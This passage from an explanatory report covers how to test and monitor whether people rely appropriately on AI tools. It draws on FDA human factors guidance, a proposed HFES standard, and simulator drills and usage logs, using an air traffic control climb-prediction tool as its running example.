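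Existing research is of limited help here. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used members of the public or other novices, and 7 simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Most measured reliance on one-off decisions, so there is little evidence about how reliance changes over months of use.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. Each satisfactory result encourages people to rely on the system more. Severe failures would correct this, but they may be too rare, and the gap may first become visible when it does serious harm.

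If the climb tool fails in 1% of shifts, independently, about 37% of controllers will see no failures in their first 100 shifts. Some may have stopped comparing predictions with the radar by then. This doesn't prove that they rely on the tool too much, since a tool that has improved deserves more reliance. Kasneci and Kasneci present an argument rather than new data, but if they are right, a notice that works in a tool's first week might not work a year later. The test should therefore include people who have used the tool for months.

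Kasneci and Kasneci recommend having users justify important decisions in their own words and adding a step that makes them think before high-impact actions. A doctor may have time to write a justification, but an air traffic controller with two converging aircraft does not.

### What the FDA asks for

Medical device makers already have guidance on this kind of testing. In human factors validation, a manufacturer shows that the intended users can use a device without serious errors. The FDA asks manufacturers to test the final design with representative users under realistic conditions, and to cover every critical task, meaning any task where a mistake could cause serious harm. Rare situations belong in the test if a mistake in them could be serious.

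Several of the FDA's other recommendations would suit a failure notice:

- Observe what people do instead of relying on their opinions, and interview them afterwards.
- Don't ask them to think aloud during the test, because they wouldn't do so at work.
- Let some time pass between training and testing, because people forget.
- Record close calls, in which somebody makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm.
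- Use neutral, open-ended questions to check knowledge that behaviour can't reveal.

In a close call with the climb tool, a controller might approve a climb using a bad prediction, then see the problem on radar and stop the climb. The notice has still failed, even though nobody is hurt.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a problem affects one user in five, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 15 participants will encounter it. If it affects one in twenty, the chance is only 54%. A test of this size can find common problems, but it is far too small to show that one notice leads to better reliance than another.

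If participants make serious mistakes and the manufacturer responds with clearer instructions or more training, it has to provide new data showing that the change works. The same should apply to a revised failure notice, because new wording can create a new misunderstanding.

These details come from the FDA's 2016 text. The agency revised it in August as *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), but the core expectations are unchanged, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

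Separate guidance from May 2026 covers which results a manufacturer should send to the FDA. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that the final version lets manufacturers consider the history and complexity of the device's interface, and its existing safeguards, before deciding whether to submit validation data.

At a public meeting on that guidance, recorded in the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, use or labelling, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary. But an update can make a failure notice wrong without changing the screen, as with the retrained climb model earlier. The officials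 stressed that the amount of paperwork doesn't change the standard of testing.

### A proposed standard for people and AI together

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) is working on a standard for testing people and AI systems together. Its *Proposed Standard* (2025) includes testing whether people can detect and respond to inaccurate AI. The standard would cover testing from early development through changes after launch, but not tests of the AI alone.

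The working group began in October 2024 and had 12 members when HFES described its plans. Organisations had until 4 September 2025 to sign up for the review. In January 2026, the standard was still on ASNT's *IN DEVELOPMENT*, a list of forthcoming standards. In the meantime, designers can use the published outline as a checklist, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

### Drills and field data

After launch, drills can show whether people still respond correctly. Every few months, the designers could give controllers an unannounced fault in the simulator and compare the results with those from the original test. Suppose controllers kept their own right answers in 80% of cases at launch and in 60% a year later. If the drills were equally difficult, the drop would be a sign of calibration debt, and the controllers would need more practice or a better notice.

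Planting errors in live work is riskier than planting them in a simulator. A hospital could occasionally give a doctor a made-up scan with a wrong AI result, but the software would have to reveal the test before anyone acted on the result. Too many planted errors could also make doctors distrust sound results. In air traffic control, it makes sense to plant errors only in a simulator.

Real failures also provide evidence if the software records when each notice appeared, when the user acknowledged it and what they did next. Designers can't calculate the two reliance ratios from these logs, because the logs don't include the user's first answer. But radar later shows which predictions were right, so designers can compare how often controllers acted on accurate and inaccurate ones. Controllers need assurance that managers won't use the logs to punish them, or they may start pressing buttons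 just so the logs show they did.

Some patterns in the logs suggest that a notice is failing:

| Sign | Likely problem | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Users acknowledge it in under a second | They are dismissing it unread | They have seen the same notice before, or a colleague has told them |
| Users switch it off or mute it | Too many false alarms or repeats | It duplicates another alert |
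| Users do nothing differently | They don't understand it, don't believe it or can't act on it | The failure didn't affect any of their decisions |

The rewritten notice about inaccurate climb rates has 25 words and takes about six seconds to read at four words a second. A controller who dismisses it in under a second has read the first few words at most. That may be enough if the controller then opens the measured rates, but not if they keep using the predictions.

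If users switch a notice off, designers should first find out how many of its alerts were right, because removing the switch would only hide the problem. If only 31% were right, as in the earlier example, the users' decision may be understandable, and the monitor probably needs improving more than the wording does.

To detect a change in behaviour, designers need to know what users normally do. If controllers look up measured rates for 10% of climbs on an ordinary day and 11% after a notice that predictions are wrong, the notice has probably had little effect. The logs should also show behaviour returning to normal after the repair. If controllers are still leaving wider gaps a week later, they may have missed the notice that the tool was working again, or they may not believe it.
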